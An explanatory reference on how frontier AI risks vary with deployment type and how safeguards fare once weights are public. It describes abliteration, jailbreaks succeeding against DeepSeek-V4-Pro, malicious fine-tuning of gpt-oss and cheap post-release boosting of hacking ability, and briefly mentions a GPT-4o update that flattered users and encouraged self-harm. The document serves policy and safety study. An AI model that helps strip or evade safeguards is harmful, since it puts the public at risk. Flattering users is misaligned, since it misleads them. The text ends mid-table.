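# How the risks of frontier AI models depend on deployment type, and which risks remain whether or not weights are released

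## Deployment types and the three claims about them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. A company that has trained one can keep it inside the company, sell access over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. The choice affects how easily criminals can use the model, who profits from it and who can study it. Researchers, companies and governments have debated this choice for years, often as "open versus closed". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some models might become dangerous if published, others might become dangerous if kept secret, and a few might be dangerous either way.

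When a company publishes a model, it releases the weights, which are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that these fill 405 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per number and 810 at 16 bits, and that running the model takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $25,000 each. Anyone with the weights and the hardware can run the model and change it without permission. People without the hardware can rent it or use a smaller model. Some reduced versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, run on a personal computer.

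### Who controls a model under each deployment type

Deployment options are usually arranged on a scale from closed to open. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) adapted a scale with seven steps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has nearly the same one. Both scales separate chatbot apps from programming interfaces and divide the most open releases by licence. Neither has a step for access by selected partners, which matters a good deal for risk. The table below therefore uses six types and shows who holds five kinds of control under each.

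| Deployment type | Limit access | Monitor use | Apply filters | Alter the model | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Selected partners, through the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| General access through a service | Developer | Developer; firms that build on the service see their own users | Developer, and firms that build on the service | Developer | Developer |
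| Service that includes fine-tuning | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; customers within its limits | Developer |
| Public weights | Nobody, once copies circulate | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Public weights, data and code | As above | As above | As above | As above, and others can also retrain it from the start | As above |

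Under internal-only use, the model runs only inside the company that built it. The standard example is Flamingo, a Google DeepMind model that nobody outside the company could use. The developer has full control of the model and nearly all the knowledge of how it behaves, since outsiders see it at work only if the company arranges it. The model is still in use, because staff test it and do research with it.

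A developer can also give a few outsiders access to a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its cyber attack abilities and offered it on restricted terms through a programme called Project Glasswing. The risk depends heavily on whether the outsiders use the model on the developer's servers or receive the weights. Meta tried to limit the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved users in March 2023, but copies soon spread over peer-to-peer networks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite this as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce, and that weights with restricted downloads may therefore in effect be public.

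Most people use frontier models through a service, either an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). Because every request passes through the developer's computers, the developer can check who its users are, cap how much they use, filter inputs and outputs, and block an account at any time. It can also replace the model without telling anyone, which helps with safety but causes problems for customers who need stable results. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm.

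Developers can't always use these powers effectively. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that determined attackers could defeat the safeguards on closed models. Monitoring can also fail to identify misuse, which Kapoor and colleagues illustrate with the search for software flaws. A security engineer and a criminal may send the same request, so a developer can read all of it and still not know whether it is misuse.

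Some services also offer fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer's system trains the model further on them to produce a private version. The customer never receives the weights. OpenAI has offered this for several of its models, including GPT-5. The developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job. But customers have used fine-tuning to override the safeguards of hosted models, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data among the unsolved problems. They add that a developer offering fine-tuning to prepare for publishing the weights may not want to block harmful examples at all, because it wants to learn what people will try.

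Public weights change the position much more than any step before them. Zhang treats this as the critical boundary on the whole scale: on the closed side the developer can update a filter, revoke access or shut the model down, and on the open side it can do none of these. The controls do not disappear, though. They pass to whoever runs a copy. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides who may use it, keeps its patients' data on the premises and never wakes up to find that the model has changed overnight. A criminal group gets the same independence, and can switch off any filter that came with the download. (What becomes of the safeguards inside the weights is the subject of the next section.)

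How much anyone other than the user can see of a model's use depends on where the copy runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a user's own hardware, a general cloud service, and a platform that specialises in hosting models. The original developer sees nothing by default in any of these cases. A specialised host at least knows which model its customers are running, so the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. The developer can't do this when the model runs on a user's own hardware, because there is no host.

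A developer also cannot fully withdraw open weights after releasing them. Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, can take a model down, which will stop casual users but won't affect the copies people have already saved. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not have reversed that release the way it reversed the GPT-4o update. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

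A few developers also publish the training data and code, either with restrictions on use (BigScience's BLOOM) or without them (EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX). Outsiders can then see what the model was trained on and, with enough computing power, retrain it. People often call all downloadable models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them, because only their weights are released. Publishing the data and code makes little difference to the five controls, because the developer already loses most of them by releasing the weights.

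Some technical schemes are close to open-weight release. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. In another scheme, the developer publishes an encrypted model but keeps the means of preparing inputs that the model can process. Casper and colleagues count neither as open-weight release, since users cannot run the whole model on their own, and they describe both as immature. The encryption tools work on models with tens of millions of parameters, but frontier models are thousands of times larger.

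A developer can move along the scale only from closed to open, but it can do so gradually, through several deployment types. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. It could have stopped at any stage before publishing the weights.

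### The three claims

Casper and colleagues make their three claims in three consecutive sentences near the end of the paper, in a passage on uncertainties:

- Some models, even with safeguards, might enable acute misuse if developers deploy them with open weights. Acute misuse means deliberate use to cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyber attack.
- Other models "might significantly hinder open-science or concentrate large amounts of power" if their weights stay closed.
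- Others still might pose major risks whatever the deployment type.

Only the first claim includes the words "even with safeguards", which make it stronger because it then covers models that remain dangerous when released openly, even after a careful developer has done what it can. The second claim combines two different harms, one to research and one to the distribution of power, and a model could cause either without the other. The third claim leaves open what the risks are and whether they are the same under every deployment type.

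Casper and colleagues first circulated the paper in September 2025. It appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026 and on the preprint server arXiv that August. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments, repeated the three sentences almost word for word and cited the paper for them. Casper was one of its lead writers. The repetition shows that a large and varied group was willing to endorse the claims, but it adds no new evidence for them.

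Both texts present the three claims as hypotheses. They use "might" in all three sentences, and neither names a model that falls under any of the claims or estimates how many do. Casper and colleagues also ask researchers and policymakers to stay open to evidence for and against the idea that some models pose large risks under certain kinds of deployment. In the same place, they warn against "openness washing" and "safety washing", which mean passing something off as more open or safer than it is.

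### Marginal risk

A published model can give dangerous help without adding much risk if the same help is easy to find elsewhere. Researchers call the risk that a release adds its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues gave the standard definition in 2024, as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond the risk from closed models or older technologies such as web search. Several of them had already used the term in a December 2023 brief by Bommasani and colleagues, where they criticized studies of AI and biological weapons for counting information as dangerous when it was also on Wikipedia.

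To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues first identify a threat and the people behind it. They then ask how large the risk is without open models and what defences already exist. Next, they ask how much risk open models add and how easily new defences could counter it. Finally, they state their assumptions and uncertainties. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. This finding concerns the evidence in those studies, which covered models far weaker than today's.

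Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. A capable open model may add a great deal of risk compared with web search, but little compared with an equally capable closed model if people can easily get around the closed model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer. They also say that marginal risk is not enough to decide a release, because it leaves out the benefits of publishing and the downsides of not publishing, and covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Their definition is also limited to deliberate misuse, so it excludes accidents and concentrated power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition that includes any increase in risk to society.

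The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also briefly raises the problem that small increases in risk add up. If developers compare each new open model only with a world that already contains the previous one, they may find each increase negligible and never notice that the total has grown past what people would have accepted in one step.

### A formal reading

Casper and colleagues leave their claims in words, as does the Singapore Consensus. The reading in symbols that follows is this reference's own.

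Let *d* stand for a deployment type, and let L(*d*) be the expected large-scale harm if a developer deploys a given model in that way. To get L(*d*) in principle, one lists the harms that could follow, multiplies the size of each by its probability and adds up the results. Let T be the most expected harm that is tolerable. Four of the six deployment types count as closed, so L(closed) here means the value for the least harmful of the four, and L(open) likewise the lower value of the two open ones. The claims then say that models might exist for which:

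- L(open) > T and L(closed) ≤ T (first claim);
- L(closed) > T and L(open) ≤ T (second claim);
- L(*d*) > T for every *d* (third claim).

The only missing combination is the one where both values are at or below T. A model in this category is tolerable whether open or closed, so its developer can choose between the two on other grounds, such as cost or the benefits to users.

The second claim makes sense only if L includes, besides attacks and accidents, the harm of concentrated power and the damage that outside researchers would have prevented with the weights. People will disagree about T and about how to weigh a monopoly against a cyber attack, and the inequalities only show where those disagreements lie.

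L(open) is also harder to estimate than L(closed), because it must cover everything that anyone will later do with the weights, including alterations that nobody yet knows how to make. A developer that has underestimated L(closed) can still tighten its filters or withdraw the model. This is one reason Tse and colleagues want the warning thresholds for open-weight models set at a lower capability level. In the terms used here, T stays the same, but L(open) reaches it at a lower capability level than L(closed) does. Tse and colleagues add that the assessment depends on how well a society can absorb harm at the time of release, so the same model might fall under the first claim this year and under none of the three after several years of work on defences.

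One model can raise several of these concerns at once, although "some", "others" and "others still" suggest that each model raises only one. For example, a model might help attackers if its weights were public and give its owner great power if they were not. If both harms are large enough, L(*d*) exceeds T for every *d*, so the model satisfies the third inequality even though no single danger is present in every deployment type. A model can also satisfy it because of a single danger, as when it pursues aims its developers never intended and does serious damage wherever it runs. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That judgement concerns the difference between L(open) and L(closed), both of which could still exceed T.

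A closed model may run inside one company or serve hundreds of millions of people, and L(closed) is above zero in either case. The third claim is demanding because it requires even internal use to be intolerable. Deleting the model or never training it is not a deployment type, but these may be the only choices left for a model that fits the third claim, unless the developer can find safeguards that lower L(*d*) for at least one *d*.

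## What happens to safeguards when weights are public

Developers usually protect a frontier model with external filters and account checks, and train it to refuse harmful requests. They sometimes also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model or keep it out of the training data. The claim that some open models might enable acute misuse "even with safeguards" depends on how much of this protection still works once someone has downloaded the weights. The user can run the model without external filters, and refusal training is easy to undo. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder, although the evidence comes from small models and mostly from biology.

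### External safeguards

A filter is often a second, smaller model that checks requests and answers. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the main model can leave the filter out, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. The developer's monitoring and account bans don't apply to that copy either.

Some developers publish filters alongside their open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. A school that runs its own chatbot can use one of these filters to protect its pupils and to stop some of them from misusing the chatbot. But a criminal who runs a private copy of a model has no reason to install one. Published filters therefore reduce accidents and casual misuse much more than acute misuse.

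### Trained refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on examples of harmful requests and suitable replies. This training changes the weights, so anyone who downloads them also gets the refusals, but it does not remove what the model learned earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring the hidden abilities back. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may unintentionally remove some of them.

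When weights are public, many people deliberately remove the safeguards. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration changes a model's weights so that it can no longer refuse requests. This used to require a senior data scientist, but Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. The total number of models with their safeguards removed is higher, because people also use other methods.

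The count measures how easy and popular the practice has become, but it reveals little about harm because it covers published files, and nobody can see how people use them privately. The evidence of misuse that WXXI News reports is anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and users of a cybercrime forum discussed stripping a model to make scam calls. Stripped models also have legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

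Refusals can fail even when nobody has altered the model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. With three kinds of jailbreak, between 98% and 100% of the attacks succeeded in every area, and the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. The quickest one, which worked every time, was a prompt already shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

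Struppek and colleagues ran these tests through DeepSeek's official API, not on downloaded weights. Their result therefore shows how weak the refusals were to begin with, and closed models have jailbreaks too. Publishing the weights matters more after someone finds a jailbreak, because DeepSeek can block it on its own service, but the same prompt will keep working on every copy that people have already downloaded.

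### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods go further than refusal training by trying to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. Circuit breaking, one of the best known, trains the model so that text on a chosen subject scrambles its internal activity and it can no longer answer coherently. In practice the knowledge returns quickly, which suggests that most of it was still there. If it had been erased, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

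Researchers measure a safeguard's resistance to tampering by how many steps of adversarial fine-tuning it withstands. In each step, the attacker trains the model on a small batch of examples, which adjusts the weights slightly. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the effects of the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Some researchers have designed training methods to resist tampering, and they often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other people tested these methods, the best method withstood only several hundred steps.

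Some of this gap may arise because one figure counts training steps and the other counts examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps. But outside testers also try attacks that the inventors did not prepare for, and Casper and colleagues note that most of these methods train a model against only a narrow range of attacks. The methods that resist attacks for longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so a developer that wants people to use its model has little reason to adopt them.

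Tamper-resistant training that withstands several hundred steps of fine-tuning will not stop a determined attacker. Someone who has the hardware, code and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand at little extra cost. The training may deter people with very little time or skill, but they can often use jailbreaks or models whose safeguards others have already removed.

### Filtering the training data

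O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. They targeted biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous, so that they could study and publish the results safely. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. In the filter's first stage, a simple search kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, and more than 90% of documents passed. In the second, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents classified the rest as documents to keep or remove.

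The filtering took little computing power because the language model had to read less than a tenth of the data. It used an estimated 0.83% as much computing power as training and took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. It was not very precise, though. The strictest version skipped the second stage and threw out everything the word search flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training, including a lot of harmless biology.

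They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models learned from filtered data and others from unfiltered data, and the team applied circuit breaking to some of them for comparison. The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed the questions that models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

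On the harder test, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. The team measured no loss of general knowledge. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not undo the effect of filtering. One attack, which directly manipulated a model's internal activity, raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder test, so it may have improved the models' guessing more than their knowledge.

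These 10,000 steps can't be compared directly with the several hundred that Casper and colleagues report, because the lower figure comes from outsiders trying to break other people's methods, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. Casper and O'Brien are the first two names on both papers. O'Brien and colleagues admit that a better attack might have recovered more. But they used the same attacks on filtered models and on models with circuit breaking, and filtering did much better, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the exact number of steps.

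It is unclear whether 10,000 steps is enough, since the attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which a small group could easily manage. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and hire experts to assemble something similar. Nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

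The models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as they had. Larger models may need much stricter filters, because they can learn more from the few documents a filter misses and may infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Results from other studies vary. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study of its open-weight model gpt-oss, in which one version of filtering did not work. They also cite evidence that filtering works for broad fields of science and engineering but not for some narrow topics.

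Filtering does not work well for attitudes either. Models trained on little toxic text can still produce it, and some are easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude or agreeing to a bad request requires no precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory method is a set of exact facts from a few documents. The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that confident errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

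### Looking things up

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models less able to use it, so combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better than either alone. But every defence failed when the models were fine-tuned and also given the abstracts.

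The result matters because many people now use models as agents that can search the web. Filtering could still be useful against these agents. The team designed the questions so that a layperson could easily answer them with the abstract in hand. A high score therefore shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a short text, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. But a good model reads much faster than a person and can combine many sources. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

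The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. A developer could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, then connect the model to a library of that material for approved researchers only. The developer can't restrict access this way once the weights are public, because users can connect their copies to any documents they can find.

### Offensive cyber ability

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in a small, recognisable part of the data. Hacking knowledge doesn't fit this description well. A model must understand a program's code and find its flaws whether it is repairing the program or attacking it. Much of this skill comes from ordinary programming data, which no developer wants to remove. Casper and colleagues list the separation of attack from defence as an open question.

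Three Chinese companies tried filtering their training data in the autumn of 2026, and Moonshot published the clearest measurement of the effect. It removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, about a tenth lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the restrictions. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor because other improvements outweighed the effect of the filtering. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a standard that a model can meet while still being more useful to a hacker than any earlier open model.

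Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November with similar restrictions. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista, reports that the company limited cyber training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. The company said it would publish the weights later, together with a safety report. A Straits Times article with the same title lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the material left out. Security teams use these techniques too. In penetration testing, for instance, they attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, so Tencent may have made Hy4 less useful to defenders as well.

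Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the company filtered out offensive cyber data and kept material on detecting and repairing flaws, and that its internal experts judged the model considerably safer against offensive use. But Alibaba also kept the weights closed, which it had not done with earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). It plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

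Safety may not have been the only reason for the restrictions. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect them with a draft Chinese rule that would ban exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft might also restrict deploying "world-leading" models overseas.

The results for all three models come from the companies' own tests. The closest outside evidence concerns Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks, so nobody needed to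 remove them for this purpose, and its lower ability was what limited the danger.

Attackers can also improve a model's cyber skills after release. An attempt to break into a system either works or fails, so an agent can learn from its own attempts without an expert to mark them. *The “Bubble” of Risk* (Wei, 2025) describes experiments at Princeton in which about $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to the baseline. At the same hourly price, the 17-hour attack in *Deep Ignorance* would have cost about $150.

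One method Wei tested was fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, which requires no outside data. The shortage of good training material that might slow an attacker in biology may therefore offer less protection against hackers. The most effective method in the experiments was revising the instructions after each failure. This doesn't require access to the weights, so customers of a closed model can do it too until the provider notices.

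### What developers disclose

An outsider can rarely tell which of these protections an open model has. Casper and colleagues searched the technical documentation of ten model families for five safety measures that are especially relevant to open weights. They chose the most downloaded family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released models in 2025.

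| Safety measure | Families whose documentation mentions it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and their origin | 0 |

The six mentions of data filtering range from a sentence or two for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 to a full section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some concern the later stages of training, when the model may already have learned the dangerous material. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and three other families mentions none of the five measures. The developers may have done more than they wrote down, and the survey is from October 2025, before the cyber filtering described above. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* cites a more recent count by the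 research firm SemiAnalysis, which found in October 2026 that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%).

Poor disclosure makes it hard to know what a refusal means. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious may give the same answer to a direct question as one that learned how but has safeguards against revealing it. Only tests on altered copies of a model can show the difference, and of the developers of the ten model families, only OpenAI had reported any.

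### Why developers can't repair a release

The safeguards in a downloaded copy stay as they were at release, while attack methods keep improving. Abliteration once required a specialist, but an amateur can now do it on a cheap laptop, so safeguards have become easier to remove from models that were already public.

Keeping track of the copies is also difficult. People fine-tune open models, compress them, merge them with others and publish the results. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model or its output, but these ordinary changes often make current marks undetectable. Researchers can compare two models to see whether one descends from the other, but according to Casper and colleagues, doing this across all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. WXXI News reports that the developer of one popular tool for stripping safeguards is already working to keep it available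 in case hosting sites take stripped models down.

### From "removable" to "dangerous"

Not every open-weight model is dangerous. Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker the abilities that the refusals blocked, so the added risk is small if those abilities are weak. O'Brien and colleagues could responsibly publish their unfiltered model, which had no safeguards, along with the filtered ones because it was weaker than open models that anyone could already download. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise limits its warning about persistent and irreversible misuse to models "with dangerous capabilities".

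Because external filters and refusals can be removed once weights are public, a developer should calculate L(open) as if they did not exist, and then check whether the result is above T, as those terms are used in the previous section. Filtering the training data can reduce the ability itself, so a developer may count it as lowering the risk somewhat, but only as far as tests on altered copies support.

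Any estimate of what a released model can do also has to include the abilities an attacker could afford to add after release with fine-tuning, a search tool or repeated attempts. The $36 experiment at Princeton suggests that the resulting abilities can be a good deal greater than a standard test reveals. Because copies of the weights last, the estimate has to allow for better tools in later years.

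How capable a model must be to be dangerous depends on the harm. Helping with a biological weapon may require expert knowledge, but producing abusive images requires very little. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, worries about chatbots stripped of their safeguards that cheerfully encourage an isolated person to build a bomb, which even a fairly weak model could do. For these harms, removable safeguards are a serious problem even in models far from the frontier.

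The most capable closed models usually reach a new level of cyber ability before open models do. AISI regards the interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws. If they use that time well, an open model that later reaches the same ability may do less damage, even though anyone can remove its refusals.

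## When open release adds acute misuse risk

Publishing a model's weights adds acute misuse risk only if four conditions hold. The model must be able to help with something severely harmful, counting any improvements an attacker could make. Some people must want to cause that harm but be unable to do so without the model. They must be able to remove its safeguards, which they usually can once they have the weights. And they must be unable to get the same help from anything already available to them.

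OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025 and concluded that it did not meet the first condition and barely met the last. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example of a model that could do serious damage if its weights were public. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, because the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models.

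### How the conditions fit together

For a given type of attack, the expected harm that a release adds is roughly N × (p₁ − p₀) × H. N is the number of people who attempt the attack, p₁ is the probability that an attempt succeeds with the model, p₀ is the probability that it succeeds with the best help already available, and H is the harm that one success causes. If p₁ and p₀ are equal, the release adds no expected harm, even if the model's answers look alarming.

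Suppose 1,000 people attempt something, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A model that raises this chance by 40% adds 0.004 expected successes. If each person's chance were already 1 in 1,000, the same 40% increase would add 0.4. A study that reports only the ratio between p₁ and p₀ therefore doesn't show how large the risk is. A release might also raise N, if an easy tool leads more people to try.

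The first claim holds only if L(open) exceeds T, the most expected harm that is tolerable, and L(closed) does not, so an increase in expected harm from open release is not enough on its own.

The probabilities also depend on the attacker, and p₀ is very different for a novice and a state laboratory. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before running a test. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, says that AI amplifies the existing expertise of organisations with their own laboratories. Experts regard this as a more immediate danger than the lone amateur, although most of the published trials below tested amateurs.

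### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, developers of open models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss, OpenAI's own model, as dangerous as they could. Their method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, is still the best public example of how to test the first claim before a release.

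They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could collect specialised data but could not train such a model from scratch. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They ran it on OpenAI's internal system, which is better than the tools most real attackers would have.

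Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking.

OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist biology questions. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They then tested gpt-oss on practical know-how, finding faults in protocols, long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and problems that PhD scientists had written from their own unpublished protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests.

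The comparison models represented the help an attacker could already get. Three were open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The fourth was a version of o3 without refusals, which represented what someone might extract from a closed model by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, for example, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It scored above the human expert baseline on the long questions about biological threats but below experts at debugging protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals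 and adding web search, which an attacker could do without a large budget.

The hacking version improved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would attract attention.

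Under OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in biology, chemistry and hacking even after the fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say that these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

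Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so those models' worst cases were probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss probably added less risk than the gap in scores implies. But the team may also have missed some of gpt-oss's potential, since it used small datasets and basic tools. It also didn't retrain the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. There is some evidence that retraining on them would not have helped much, since o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving the biology data, did no better in biology.

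Because small increases in risk can add up over many releases, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well. The open model used as the baseline for comparison changed from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 in 15 months. In the more recent test, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon, with help from either Kimi K3 or the company's own model, Beam. Reflection graded the plans on 14 features that a workable protocol needs. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result.

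### What open-weight models could do by 2026

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it was probably the most capable open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its hacking ability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Kimi K3 overtook it in July. The table combines CAISI's results with those in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

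| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
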